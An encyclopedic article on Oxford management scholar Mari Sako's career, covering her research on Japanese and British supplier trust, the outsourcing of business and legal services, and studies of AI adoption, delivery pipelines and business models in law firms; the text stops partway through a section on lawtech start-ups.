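# Mari Sako's career: from supplier relations in Japan and Britain to AI in legal services

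## Education, academic posts and field of study

Mari Sako is a Japanese-British business scholar and Professor of Management Studies at the University of Oxford's Saïd Business School. Her early research compared how companies in Japan and Britain deal with their suppliers. She later turned to outsourcing and to firms that sell professional advice, especially law firms. Since the late 2010s, she has studied how artificial intelligence (AI) changes the work of lawyers and other professionals.

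### Degrees and posts

Sako took a BA in Philosophy, Politics and Economics at Oxford in 1981, an MSc in economics at the London School of Economics (LSE) in 1982, and a PhD in economics at the University of London in 1990. According to her Waseda Institute for Advanced Study profile, *酒向 真理* (her name in Japanese), she was Lecturer and then Reader in Industrial Relations at the LSE from 1987 to 1997.

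Industrial relations is the study of the relationship between employers and employees, including how they set pay, hours and working rules, what trade unions do, why strikes happen, and how law and government affect all of this. Economists, sociologists, lawyers and historians all work in the field, using the methods of their own disciplines. A good deal of the evidence comes from visiting workplaces and asking people questions, which is also how Sako has done much of her research.

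In 1997 Sako moved to Oxford and took the chair she still holds. The University of Oxford's *Professor Mari Sako* and her New College profile both list it as her current post. Oxford professors usually belong to a college as well as a department. Sako was a fellow of Templeton College, which specialised in management, from 1997 to 2007, and has been a fellow of New College since. She teaches global strategy to MBA and other business students.

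She has also held visiting positions at Kyoto University, Tokyo University, the École Polytechnique in France, the MIT Sloan School of Management and RIETI, the research institute of Japan's economics ministry. *Mari Sako*, a profile by Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for technology start-ups with a site in Oxford, also lists Waseda University in Tokyo.

In the 1990s and 2000s Sako also held an outside appointment as a researcher for MIT's International Motor Vehicle Program, an international study of the car industry. She interviewed managers and workers at car makers and their suppliers in Japan, Europe and the United States. According to the University of Oxford, what she learned there about quality control and lean production (making goods with little stock and few defects) also informs her later work on professionals. Staff profiles can make a career look more coherent than it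 was, so this claim needs checking against the studies themselves. The claim is specific, though, and if correct would help explain her move from studying car factories to studying law firms.

### Ronald Dore and the comparative method

Sako wrote her first book, *How the Japanese Learn to Work* (1989; second edition 1998), with Ronald Dore, a British sociologist who studied Japan for most of his long career. His way of working matters for nearly everything Sako did afterwards.

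The best example is Dore's own *British Factory – Japanese Factory* (1973), which compared two plants of the British company English Electric with two plants of the Japanese company Hitachi that made similar electrical goods. Dore matched the plants because technology cannot explain why two factories treat their workers differently if they make much the same products with much the same machines.

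Dore called the British system market-oriented and the Japanese one organisation-oriented. A British worker earned the going rate for a job, which depended heavily on the labour market outside the factory, and could take a skill from one employer to the next. A Hitachi worker typically joined young and expected to stay. Pay rose with age, length of service and the company's view of the worker's merit, and the union was made up of Hitachi employees.

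Dore explained these differences more by history than by culture, though many people put them down to national character. Japan industrialised late, when large corporations and mass schooling already existed elsewhere, and its big firms built their employment systems with those models in view. British firms had grown up among older craft trades and kept many of their habits. If Japanese practice comes from institutions rather than temperament, other countries can copy at least some of it, and Dore thought Britain might well move in Japan's direction.

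The obvious weakness is the sample, because four plants from two big companies cannot represent two economies. In Japan especially, workers in small firms had far less security than workers at a large company like Hitachi. But the matched comparison lets the researcher trace in detail how a rule about pay or promotion on the shop floor is supported by a school, a union or the law.

*How the Japanese Learn to Work* also examines institutions, this time in education and training. Japanese schools gave most pupils a solid general education, and large employers then did much of the vocational training themselves. This makes sense for a firm that expects to keep its recruits for decades. A firm has much less reason to pay for training if its workers may leave for a rival next year, which was a familiar complaint in Britain.

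Scholars call this kind of research the comparative study of business systems. A business system is the set of arrangements under which a country's firms operate: how banks lend, what schools teach, how unions organise, what courts will enforce, and what companies expect of each other. Creative Destruction Lab describes Sako's interest as how and why firms and markets differ around the world.

A Stanford Law School biography credits Sako with five books. The second, *Prices, Quality and Trust* (1992), compares relations between buyers and suppliers in Britain and Japan. *Japanese Labour and Management in Transition* (1997), which Sako co-edited, covers change in Japanese employment. *Are Skills the Answer?* (1999), with Colin Crouch and David Finegold, examines how far rich countries can rely on a better-trained workforce to keep people in good jobs. *Shifting Boundaries of the Firm* (2006)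 examines how Japanese companies changed what belonged to the firm and what did not, and how this affected labour.

### Economist, socio-economist, management scholar

All three descriptions fit Sako, as shown by who else has studied one of her recurring research questions.

Every firm has to choose, for each piece of work, whether to do it or pay another firm to do it. A car maker can build its own seats or order them, and a bank can employ lawyers or send its contracts to a law firm. Economists call this the make-or-buy choice. The classic treatment starts with Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist if markets are so good at organising production. He answered that using a market has its own costs, because the buyer has to find a supplier, agree on a price, write a contract and check that the supplier keeps it. So a firm will do the work itself when the total cost, including management,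 is less than the supplier's price plus the costs of using the market.

Oliver Williamson, another economist, later worked out when the costs of buying are likely to be high. Suppose a supplier builds a special tool that is useful to only one customer. Once the supplier has paid for the tool, it cannot walk away, because nobody else wants what the tool makes, and the customer can push for a lower price. The supplier can also exploit the customer if no other supplier has the tool and the production line would stop without it. Williamson used the word "opportunism" for pursuing one's own interest by deceit or by exploiting a partner's weak position. A contract can rule out some opportunism, but it cannot cover every situation. Williamson therefore predicted that the more specialised the investment, the more likely a firm is to make something itself rather than buy it.

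That argument came from economics, the subject of Sako's degrees. The main objection came from sociology. Mark Granovetter argued in 1985 that Williamson's traders behave too much like strangers. Business people often have dealt with each other for years and expect to continue, which makes them less tempted to cheat. If that is right, a firm can safely buy things that, under Williamson's theory, it should make itself. The two views disagree about something researchers can observe, and Sako studied it in British and Japanese companies for her 1992 book.

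This dispute falls roughly within socio-economics, whose main scholarly body is the Society for the Advancement of Socio-Economics (SASE). Sako was its president in 2011–12. In *SASE Mini-Conferences* (2011), the political scientist Henry Farrell, a member of its executive committee, called it a sort of professional organisation "for economic sociologists and hangers-on like me". The theme of its 2012 annual meeting, at MIT, was what global shifts mean for business, government and labour, which is close to Sako's own interests.

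SASE's *Officers, Honorary Fellows, Executive Council, and Committees* also lists Sako as an honorary fellow, alongside economists such as Amartya Sen and Robert Solow and sociologists such as Granovetter and Wolfgang Streeck. The society gives the title to members who "represent the mission of SASE in its truest version", according to Boston College's *School Notes* (2024). When the 2024 fellowship went to Juliet Schor, who has a doctorate in economics and a post in a sociology department, SASE (2024) called the combination a true example of socio-economics in practice. Sako's background is similar, with a doctorate in economics, ten years in industrial relations and then a move to a business school.

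The third label, management scholar, comes from Sako's work in a business school. Management scholars study many of the same things as economists and sociologists, but they also want to know what a manager should do about them. After her research on Japanese car makers, Sako worked with several firms on reorganising their dealings with suppliers, according to the older of the University of Oxford's *Professor Mari Sako* profiles. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, elected her a fellow in 2021, and the University of Oxford's *Academics elected as new British Academy Fellows* records that she was one of 84 new fellows that year. The academy's entry, *Professor Mari Sako FBA*, lists her under business and management and describes her field as global business strategy and the comparative political economy of business, employment relations and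 the professions.

### Outsourcing, professions and law

A firm outsources when it reverses an earlier make-or-buy decision and starts paying another firm for work it used to do itself. Offshoring means moving work to another country. People often confuse the two because they often happen together, but either can happen alone. A London bank that hands its payroll to a company in Leeds has outsourced without offshoring. If it opens its own payroll office in India, it has offshored without outsourcing.

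Firms may also do some of a certain kind of work in-house and outsource the rest. Sako's 2016 article with Georgios Chondrakis and Paul Vaaler, listed among Sako's publications by the Waseda Institute for Advanced Study, is about how firms "make and buy", a variation on the usual phrase "make or buy". A 2010 article with Howard Gospel, also on the list, is about the same decision in personnel departments, where large companies had begun to split off administrative work and move it to shared service centres or outside suppliers.

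Legal work is a harder case because professionals do it, and most of them work in an unusual kind of firm. Professional service firms, such as law, accounting and consulting firms, sell expert advice. Many are partnerships, in which the senior professionals own the firm and share its profits. Salaried juniors do much of the detailed work under supervision and hope to become partners. The owners, managers and most senior producers are therefore largely the same people. Partners who consider sending legal work elsewhere are deciding about their own trade and the work on which their juniors learn it, whereas the managers who decide whether a car company should outsource its seats do not make seats themselves.

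Unlike other skilled occupations, professions have some control over who may practise and by what rules. Lawyers therefore have a loyalty to their profession as well as to their client and their employer. The title of Sako's 2013 article "Professionals between market and hierarchy" uses economists' terms for the choice between making and buying, in which "market" means buying and "hierarchy" means having the work done inside a firm, under a manager.

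Sako was co-director of the Novak Druce Centre for Professional Service Firms at Saïd Business School, a post listed in her older University of Oxford profile but not in the newer ones. At the time she was studying how cost pressure was driving companies to outsource and offshore legal work. The older profile also reports a finding that productivity growth in business services, unlike in manufacturing, seems to go along with more jobs, and that it helps the balance of trade.

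Sako also joined the research strategy group of the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales. The group was meant to act as "guardians" of the quality and independence of the Board's research, and its members were to come from the Board and its staff, its consumer panel, universities and the regulators (Legal Services Board, 2010). According to Stanford Law School, her research on the globalisation of legal services led to this appointment, and she also had a seat on the advisory board of the Thomson Reuters Legal Executive Institute. She ran surveys with that institute in 2016, 2018 and 2020 on alternative legal service providers, which are companies that do legal work but are not conventional law firms.

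Sako next turned to the related subject of lawtech, which is software used to produce or deliver legal services. It ranges from websites that put a customer's answers to a questionnaire into a template for a simple will to AI programs that have learned from thousands of contracts to pick out unusual clauses. She came to the subject through a publicly funded Oxford project on AI and English law, in which she studied law firms' business models and lawtech start-ups.

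She has also written regularly for people who build such systems. Sako contributes to the technology strategy and management column in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computing professionals. Sako (2020) wrote there about AI and professional work more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. A 2024 column, *How Generative AI Fits into Knowledge Work*, is about the kind of AI that writes text. *Importance of geopolitics in AI development* (Sako, 2026) is about the rivalry between states over the resources that AI needs.

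## Trust between companies, outsourcing and the turn to professional services

### British and Japanese suppliers

Sako's 1992 book *Prices, Quality and Trust* grew out of a common question in Western industry at the time: why were Japanese manufacturers so competitive? Sako looked at one possible reason, how manufacturers deal with their suppliers. *Setting the scene* (1992), an early chapter of the book, describes her study of three customer companies and 36 suppliers in the electronics industry in Britain and Japan.

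Sako placed trading relationships between companies on a spectrum from the arm's-length contractual relation (ACR) to the obligational contractual relation (OCR). In an ACR, trade is short-term, spelled out in contracts and spread over many partners. In an OCR, trade is long-term and mutually dependent, and the two sides leave much unwritten. She defined the spectrum by eleven features that a researcher can check in a real company, and named the main ones in the book's *Conclusions* (1992). Companies near the OCR end depend more on each other for business and expect to go on trading for longer. They rely less on contracts, and a supplier may accept an order before the price is fixed. They also share technical know-how without charging for it, and share the risk of a downturn in business.

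Dependence is the easiest of these to measure. Sako (1992), in *The analysis of supplier companies*, reported that British makers of printed circuit boards often thought one customer should take at most 15 per cent of their business. In electronic assembly the usual British figure was 25 per cent. A circuit-board maker that keeps to 15 per cent needs at least seven customers, and can probably survive losing any one of them. Many Japanese suppliers preferred to have three major customers with a third of the business each, which they called the "three pillar principle". Losing one of them would be a disaster, so the arrangement only makes sense if the supplier expects them to stay. In practice, too, Japanese suppliers had fewer customers on average and depended more on each.

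In *Employment system links*, Sako (1992) connected this with how the two countries employed people, a parallel Ronald Dore had already noticed. Large Japanese companies tended to keep both suppliers and workers for a long time, while in Britain both ties were looser. Sako thought the resemblance arose because two companies find it easier to trust each other's skill and good intentions if their workforces are stable and can adapt to new tasks.

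She concluded only that there seemed to be good grounds for thinking that OCR can contribute to performance. A study of 36 suppliers in one industry can hardly support a stronger claim, since Japanese and British electronics companies differed in many other ways that might also explain their results.

### Three kinds of trust

When a contract leaves a lot out, each side has to rely on the other for the rest. Sako distinguished three kinds of trust. Contractual trust is the expectation that a partner will keep its agreements. Competence trust is the expectation that it can do what it says it will do. Goodwill trust is the expectation that it will do more than the contract requires, for the benefit of both, and will not take unfair advantage.

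Sako and Helper (1996), in *Determinants of Trust in Supplier Relations*, gave the example of a supplier that withholds a vital piece of technical information. If the supplier has otherwise delivered everything it promised, the customer has no complaint under the contract, so contractual trust is intact. Nobody doubts the supplier's competence either. But by the standard of goodwill trust, the supplier has behaved opportunistically, because it has kept to the letter of the agreement and ignored its spirit.

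Trust in this sense is more than the absence of opportunism. A customer may be sure that a supplier will never cheat and still not expect its help in a crisis. Goodwill also involves a looser idea of repayment, since a favour may be returned much later and in a different form.

Oliver Williamson, the economist whose theory of opportunism Sako had set out to examine, objected to this use of the word "trust" in 1993. In Sako and Helper's account, he thought that a company weighing the costs and benefits of cooperation is calculating, and that economists should keep the word for personal relations, in which he assumed that people do not monitor each other. Sako and Helper replied that he had confused monitoring with constant calculation. Companies that trust each other often monitor each other closely from time to time, as people do in some marriages and friendships, but they need not work out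 the gain from every action. Case studies also provided evidence of trust between companies outlasting the people who established it.

This disagreement is partly about what the word "trust" means, but Sako and Helper saw that part of it could be tested. If trust exists only between individuals, and trustworthy individuals are scattered at random among companies, then a customer company's general habits should not affect how much its suppliers trust it.

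### The car-parts survey

In 1993 Sako and Susan Helper, an American economist, sent questionnaires to more than 3,000 companies that sold parts directly to car makers. They received answers from 675 suppliers in the United States and 472 in Japan, response rates of 55 and 30 per cent. Each company answered about its most important customer and one typical product. Sako and Helper had some people translate the questions into Japanese and others translate them back, to check that the two versions meant the same thing.

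Respondents rated eight statements about trust and opportunism from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement that the customer might try to take unfair advantage, given the chance, averaged 1.90 in Japan and 2.87 in the United States. The statement that the customer would always treat the supplier fairly averaged 3.91 in Japan and 2.97 in the United States. The gap was much smaller for the statement closest to Sako's definition of goodwill trust, that the customer would help in ways the agreement did not require, which averaged 3.17 in Japan and 3.02 in the United States.

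Sako and Helper then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions whose answers rise and fall together. The American answers produced one main group of six questions, which they labelled distrust. American suppliers that thought a customer unfair also tended to think its advice unhelpful and to see its requests for information as checking up on them. The Japanese answers separated into customer opportunism, goodwill trust and competence trust. Sako and Helper suggested that American suppliers often lacked the information to tell why a customer had let them down, so distrust in one area spread to others.

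The Japanese result is fragile. The survey measured goodwill trust with two questions and competence trust with one. The two goodwill questions had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.599. Alpha measures how consistent the answers to a group of questions are, and researchers usually look for at least 0.7. The question meant to capture contractual trust fitted none of the groups, and the authors dropped it from the analysis. So the survey supports the idea that trust can be more than the opposite of opportunism, but it does not confirm each of Sako's three kinds separately.

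The authors then used regression to estimate how strongly distrust was associated with each of many factors, holding the others constant. Across both countries, suppliers distrusted their customers less if they expected the customer's business to continue for longer. The number of years they had traded together made no difference. Longer written contracts went with more distrust, the opposite of what the authors had predicted. The results for expected duration and for contracts were weak, statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. There was firmer evidence that distrust was lower where the customer gave technical help, and higher where the supplier had to hand over much more information than it received.

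Whether the customer owned the supplier also made no difference to how much opportunism the supplier expected from it. In Williamson's theory, a customer that buys its supplier can control the supplier's opportunism, but Sako and Helper were asking about the customer's behaviour, and American car makers had closed or sold parts divisions they owned. Williamson's theory fit the findings better on investment and uncertainty. Suppliers expected more opportunism when they had invested in equipment or training for one customer and faced an uncertain market, at least where that customer could replace them fairly quickly.

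The customer's nationality mattered more than the supplier's. American-owned suppliers in the United States distrusted Japanese car makers less than they distrusted American ones. Japanese-owned suppliers that sold to American car makers were about as distrustful as American-owned suppliers with the same kind of customer. A Japanese disposition to trust people can't easily explain this pattern. General Motors was especially distrusted, even after controlling for the other factors measured, and suppliers were less distrustful of customers that welcomed their suggestions and let them share the savings. A company's habits therefore do seem to matter, though Williamson could still reply that suppliers had correctly calculated that General Motors was a risky customer.

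Sako and Helper also compared customers that could replace the supplier within about eight months with those that would need longer. Technical help and information from the customer were associated with more goodwill trust only in the first group. This fits Sako's view that trust is about what a partner does when it has a choice.

The second half of the paper matters more than the combined results, because statistical tests showed that the two countries followed different patterns.

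| | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Longer history of trading | Suppliers expected less opportunism | Suppliers expected more opportunism |
| Longer written contract | No link with opportunism, but less goodwill trust | More opportunism, no link with goodwill trust |
| Technical help from the customer | More goodwill trust | No link with goodwill trust |

Past trading seemed not to matter in the combined figures because it had opposite effects in Japan and the United States. Japanese suppliers appeared to take a long record as a sign that the customer would stay. American suppliers with a long record remembered years of hostile bargaining. This suggests that long dealings alone do not always lead companies to trust each other.

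American suppliers that had been with a customer for four years or less had contracts with a median length of three years, while those that had been with a customer for more than 40 years had one-year contracts. Perhaps long contracts failed to prevent opportunism, or perhaps companies wrote them because they already expected it. A survey taken at one moment cannot show which explanation is right. Cause and effect are also hard to separate for technical help in Japan, since a car maker may well choose to help the suppliers it already gets on with.

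The findings also call for caution because one person answered for each company and the authors did not ask the car makers for their views. In addition, the factors they measured accounted for only 14 per cent of the variation in goodwill trust, compared with 41 per cent of the variation in distrust.

### From factories to business services

By the mid-2000s companies were paying other firms to run their payroll, computer systems and personnel departments, as well as to supply parts. In *Outsourcing and Offshoring*, Sako (2006) treated this as a way of reorganising the company, in which managers first separate a function such as personnel from the rest of the business and may then hand it to a supplier.

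In *Outsourcing and Offshoring*, Sako reviewed British official statistics showing that productivity in business services grew by over 20 per cent in seven years, while employment grew by 20 per cent. If productivity here means output per worker, total output must have risen by more than 40 per cent. Sako looked for the explanation in specialisation, standard ways of working and a move towards more valuable services. Some of the growth in jobs, however, may only reflect reclassification. When a manufacturer outsources its payroll office, the clerks may do the same work as before, but statisticians now count them under business services.

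The article also helps explain why Sako, who had studied factories, became interested in offices. Some services were becoming more like products, and she argued that standardisation and digital technology would affect highly skilled jobs as well as low-skilled ones. She described the future of productivity in these services as on a knife-edge between more standardisation and customised solutions. According to the University of Oxford, her research suggested that outsourcing works best for the buyers as a strategic decision central to a restructuring, and less well as a response to fashion.

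Gospel and Sako (2010), in *The unbundling of corporate functions*, traced how two consumer goods makers, Procter & Gamble and Unilever, outsourced personnel work. Procter & Gamble, which was already fairly centralised, first gathered the work into an internal centre that served the whole company, then outsourced it. Unilever was more decentralised and used the outsourcing to standardise its systems around the world.

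The authors argued that the route affects which capabilities end up with the supplier and which stay with the customer. This is plausible, because a company that has already reorganised its own personnel work should know quite well what it is buying, whereas one that reorganises with the supplier's help may later find the supplier hard to replace. But the two companies, like Dore's matched factories, may not be typical.

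### Legal work

By 2008, Sako was researching legal work. Companies had already begun to move some of it abroad. GE Plastics opened its own office in India in 2001 to draft contracts, and other legal departments followed. Law firms were also exploring the idea, through either their own offices or independent providers.

Sako (2008), in *Global Strategies in the Legal Marketplace*, found that legal services were being split up in much the same way as corporate functions. One component was being separated from the management of client relationships and moved to other owners and other countries. She traced the demand to large companies that wanted to cut their legal costs and to law firms that were becoming more like corporations. Providers had three strategies for making a profit, and which one suited a provider depended partly on how it had entered the business and partly on whether a corporation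 or a law firm controlled the chain of work. A 2009 version, *Global Strategies in the Legal Services Marketplace*, gave more attention to the effect of institutions.

In *Globalization of knowledge-intensive professional services* (2009), a magazine column for computing professionals, Sako asked whether standardisation makes the outsourcing of professional work inevitable. A blogger who covered the legal outsourcing trade wrote in *An Academic Perspective and Knowledge Decomposition* (2009) that she was one of very few academics studying the subject in depth. "Knowledge decomposition" means breaking legal work into parts, a necessary step before outsourcing any of them.

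There are good reasons to think that not all professional work will be outsourced as payroll has been. Sako's 2013 article "Professionals between market and hierarchy" drew attention to tacit knowledge (what people know but find hard to write down) and to problems that have no routine solution. Lawyers' control over who may practise is another obstacle. Sako has continued to study distance, and *Leveraging or Overcoming Distance?* (Sako and Peo, 2024) examined how it has influenced the strategy and structure of professional service firms.

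### Companies that make and buy

Most large companies employ their own lawyers and also hire law firms. In 2010 Sako interviewed 52 in-house lawyers at large companies in the United States and Britain about how they divided the work. Sako, Chondrakis and Vaaler (2016) reported in *How Do Plural-Sourcing Firms Make and Buy?* that outside firms received between 12 and 93 per cent of a company's legal budget. Some departments were bringing work in-house, while others were sending more out. A lawyer at an investment bank said that nothing had to stay in-house.

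Some of the relationships described in the interviews resemble those of the electronics suppliers. One chief lawyer used only three law firms and did not make them compete on price, while another made sure the firms knew they were competing. Lawyers draft detailed contracts for their clients, but their own agreements with those clients were open-ended, often deliberately.

Sako and colleagues called these two approaches relationship-based and bargaining-based, and cited the 1992 book in describing the first. They expected a company that relies on relationships to outsource more, because it spends less on choosing suppliers and setting up dealings with them, has less opportunism to guard against, and is more likely to find the skills it needs among law firms it already uses. A company that bargains hard has to keep more lawyers of its own, partly so that it can threaten to take the work back.

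Williamson had doubted that companies really make and buy the same thing. He suspected that when they seem to, the work done inside differs from the work done outside in ways that researchers have missed. Sako and colleagues therefore began with patent prosecution, the fairly standardised job of drafting and filing patent applications. Their sample covered 298,332 applications filed between 1993 and 2006 by 131 companies from the Fortune 500 list of the largest American companies. On average, the companies handled 36 per cent of their applications in-house.

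To measure how far a company concentrated its outside work on a few law firms, the authors used this formula:

Concentration = (P × Σs² − 1) ÷ (P − 1)

P is the number of applications the company sends out in a year, and s is each law firm's share of them. The result is 1 if one law firm gets all ten of a company's applications, about 0.44 if two firms get five each, and 0 if ten firms get one each. The authors also measured how regularly the company had used the same law firms over the previous three years, and how wide a range of technologies those firms covered.

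Companies with fewer, more stable and more broadly capable law firms did less of the patent work themselves. Companies were also much more likely to outsource patent applications in technologies that were new to them, usually to a law firm they already used. But companies that both used few law firms and kept them for a long time did more of the work in-house than either practice alone would predict, which the authors interpret as a precaution against depending on those firms too much.

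The authors then looked at legal services as a whole, using data on 284 Fortune 500 companies from 2004 to 2011. They had no direct measure of how much work stayed in-house, so they counted in-house lawyers and tried to adjust for how much legal work each company had. The median company had 34 in-house lawyers, and General Electric had more than 1,200. The main pattern was the same, but the evidence for the precaution was weaker and disappeared in the most demanding statistical test.

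These results favour Mark Granovetter's side of the old argument with Williamson, since companies with lasting relationships seem more willing to buy what they could make themselves. But the authors inferred trust from who worked for whom rather than measuring it, and the car-parts survey had shown that an American supplier could stay with a customer for decades and trust it less. Companies also choose their law firms and the size of their legal departments together, so it is hard to say which choice influences the other. The authors used each company's earlier choices to try to separate the two, but did not regard the result as definitive. They counted only law firms as outside suppliers, leaving out contract lawyers and accounting firms with legal expertise.

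## AI in legal services: tasks, teams and business models

After studying how companies divide legal work between in-house lawyers and outside firms, Sako turned to how it is divided between people and software. The Economic and Social Research Council, which funds social science in Britain, gave £1.2 million to a University of Oxford project called "Unlocking the Potential of AI for English Law". John Armour, a professor of law and finance, led the project, and Sako was one of eight researchers the university listed when it announced the award. The researchers worked with the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, and with large law firms such as Slaughter and May.

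Sako's part was to find out how AI changes what lawyers do and how their firms organise the work. She and Armour did much of this with Richard Parnham, a research fellow at the business school. They surveyed solicitors and interviewed more than 50 people who were introducing AI in law firms, companies' legal departments and alternative providers.

The project ran from 2019 to 2021, so all its evidence predates ChatGPT. AI for lawyers then mostly meant machine learning, in which software learns from examples labelled by people to recognise things such as a type of contract clause. Some products were expert systems, which follow rules written by people.

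### Tasks instead of jobs

Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, published *The End of Lawyers?* in 2008 and has suggested that today's professions may fade as blacksmiths and candle makers did. Other scholars, including Dana Remus and Frank Levy, thought software could automate only a small part of lawyers' work.

Sako finds it more useful to ask how AI affects tasks than how it affects jobs, because a lawyer's job consists of many tasks and AI affects them in different ways. She explained this in a talk to a Japanese audience, which appears in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Services*, by Sako, Iwakura and colleagues. AI substitutes for lawyers in repetitive work on large amounts of text, such as searching documents for passages relevant to a lawsuit. It augments other tasks, meaning that AI and people improve each other's work. Sako calls lawyers consumers of AI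 when they use its output, such as search results that can improve their advice on a merger, and producers when they help to build or run the system, for example by labelling the clauses it learns from.

Armour and Sako (2020), in *AI-Enabled Business Models in Legal Services*, explained why machine learning would not be used for every task. A system needs many past examples, which do not exist for a problem that nobody has solved before. Labelling the examples takes expensive legal expertise, so it only pays if the same task comes up often. They also thought software would deal poorly with clients, because people often say things that make sense only in context.

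Sako and Susskind disagree less than they appear to. Sako expected fewer lawyers to do traditional advisory work, and in *Augmented Lawyering* she, Armour and Parnham expected fiercer competition to become a partner. A profession can lose many of its tasks and shrink greatly but still survive. Armour and Sako acknowledge Susskind's reply to the task-based approach, which is that software need not do what lawyers do if it gets clients the result they want more cheaply. A list of lawyers' present tasks could miss that kind of change. Sako comes close to this point when she says that clients' problems are rarely legal ones, though legal analysis might help to solve them.

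### The delivery pipeline

Sako had done research in car factories, and she describes AI-enabled legal work as an assembly line. Much legal work, she said, still resembles a craftsman building a whole car alone. Her example of the alternative is a project to predict which contract clauses are likely to cause disputes:

1. Lawyers define the problem, and process and project specialists plan the work.
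2. Data scientists choose or design an AI model and test it.
3. Lawyers and data scientists collect the contracts, make sure the data are secure, and label the clauses.
4. The software predicts which clauses will cause trouble.
5. Lawyers review the predictions. If they are poor, the team adjusts the labels or the model and runs it again.
6. Lawyers explain the results to the client and give advice.

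Only step 4 happens without people. Junior lawyers now label examples instead of reading through the documents, and senior lawyers check the software's findings rather than a junior's.

In *AI-assisted lawtech*, Parnham, Sako and Armour (2021) describe a law firm where seven people, six of them lawyers, spent half their time labelling data for a partner software company. Suppliers often described their products as already trained, but a specialist at a large firm said that none was ready for live deals. For some matters, human reviewers were still quicker and cheaper.

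Most steps need more than one kind of expert, so lawyers work day to day with data scientists, project managers or other specialists in what Sako calls a multidisciplinary team (MDT). She claimed that the pipeline suits more legal work than a typical lawyer might think, but did not claim that it suits every kind.

### The survey of solicitors

If AI needs multidisciplinary teams (MDTs), lawyers who work in them should use it more than other lawyers. The researchers tested this with an online survey, run with the Law Society from November 2019 to January 2020. They sent it to 10,000 randomly chosen solicitors and received 353 valid replies. Solicitors counted as working in an MDT if they worked daily with at least one legal project manager, process mapping expert, data analyst, or IT or innovation expert, a definition Sako called generous.

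In the talk, Sako reported that 48.5 per cent of in-house lawyers worked in MDTs, against 35.6 per cent of those in law firms. Armour and colleagues give lower figures from the same survey, with 28 per cent in law firm partnerships and 35 per cent elsewhere. This smaller gap could easily be due to chance, and it became statistically significant only when they allowed for other factors, such as the solicitor's experience and use of other technology.

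The link between MDTs and AI is much firmer. Sako reported that 40.5 per cent of lawyers in MDTs used AI for due diligence (checking a company's contracts and liabilities before a deal), against 18.2 per cent of all lawyers. Parnham and colleagues give 18.2 per cent for law firms and 16.4 per cent for the whole sample, so the talk may give the law-firm figure by mistake, but the gap is wide either way. Counting all uses, 67 per cent of lawyers in MDTs used AI, compared with 43 per cent of other lawyers. If there were no link, a difference at least that large would appear in fewer than one sample in 10,000.

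The response rate, below 3.5 per cent, was very low. Solicitors interested in technology were probably more likely to answer, especially because the researchers also shared the survey link through the Law Society's technology committee and social media. Legal Futures' *Don't believe the hype* reported that they made "no claim to the representativeness of our sample". The percentages are therefore weak evidence about solicitors in general. Comparisons within the sample are somewhat more reliable, but they cannot establish cause and effect. An MDT may help a firm to adopt AI, a firm that adopts AI may need an MDT, or a rich employer may pay for both.

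The Oxford figures for AI use are now out of date. LexisNexis' *Two-thirds of UK Lawyers Now Use AI, Yet Firm Culture Slows Progress* (2025) reported that 61 per cent of UK lawyers used generative AI at work, up from 46 per cent in January of that year. LexisNexis' *Scaling up* put the figure at 94 per cent of 543 UK legal professionals by mid-2026. Local Government Lawyer's *Survey finds widespread adoption of AI by legal professionals but concerns remain*, which appears to cover the same survey, reported that 69 per cent used AI for legal research, compared with the Oxford figure of 27.2 per cent in 2020.

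LexisNexis sells AI to lawyers, and its surveys cover the whole United Kingdom and only generative AI, so the comparison with 2020 is rough. But another software company, Clio, found much the same in 2026. In its survey of more than 500 British and Irish legal professionals, 89 per cent used AI, the Law Gazette reported. It is unlikely that nearly all of them work every day with data scientists or project managers, so the link with MDTs has probably weakened for lawyers who only consume AI.

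Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026), which drew on answers from more than 700 lawyers, concluded that AI was no "efficiency bombshell".

### Four business models

Firms can make money from the pipeline in several ways. A business model is how a firm creates value for customers and keeps part of it as income. Armour and Sako distinguished four business models in legal services.

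| Business model | What the client wants | Usual way of charging | What the provider needs most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal advisory | Advice on its own particular problem | By the hour | Lawyers with a good reputation |
| Legal operations | Efficient, predictable handling of repeated work | Fixed fee | Skill in managing processes and projects |
| Legal technology | Software | Subscription or licence | Software developers and intellectual property |
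| Consulting | Help in choosing technology and organising legal work | By the hour | Experience across several fields |

Sako explains the hourly fee by calling legal advice a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot check even after using it. A client whose contract never leads to a dispute may not know whether the lawyer drafted it well, just as a patient who recovers may not know whether the medicine worked. Since the client cannot easily put a price on the result, the lawyer charges for time. In their earlier article, Armour and Sako had called legal advice an experience good, whose quality the client can judge after delivery. The later term fits better, but it raises a problem for hourly fees, since a client who cannot judge the advice can hardly judge how many hours it should have taken. The client has to rely on the lawyer's reputation for both.

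Partnership protects a law firm's reputation. Because the partners share the profits, each loses money if another does bad work. As lawyers, they can also judge one another's work and that of their juniors. Legal operations and legal technology need a wider mix of people, as well as money to invest before any income arrives. Armour and Sako thought a company suited these businesses better, since it can sell shares to outsiders and pay staff of any profession in shares.

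Firms also combine the models. Elevate and UnitedLex, which began in legal operations, set up their own law firms, and the law firm Simmons & Simmons bought a lawtech start-up. A newer firm, Covenant, charges a fixed fee for an AI review of documents and an hourly rate for its lawyers' work, according to Chambers' *A Spotter's Guide to the AI Law Firm*.

Hourly billing is no longer the norm everywhere. According to Clio's figures for 2026, in Legal Futures' *Inside the UK & Ireland Legal Insights Report 2026*, fixed fees account for 53 per cent of matters and hourly billing for 32 per cent. These are shares of matters rather than revenue, so a simple will counts as much as a large merger.

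Most law firms in the Oxford interviews preferred to buy AI tools or develop them with a partner, and few built their own. Armour and Sako saw a familiar danger in this make-or-buy choice. When a law firm trains a supplier's software, the training may be useless on any other system, and the supplier can then demand better terms. They suggested that this was why some firms had bought shares in their suppliers, as Slaughter and May did with Luminance.

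### Start-ups and their founders

Many of those suppliers were young companies. Sako and several colleagues compared just over 300 lawtech and fintech (financial technology) start-ups in London, New York and the San Francisco Bay area. They recorded where just over 600 founders had studied and worked, and whether their background was in coding, law, finance or management.

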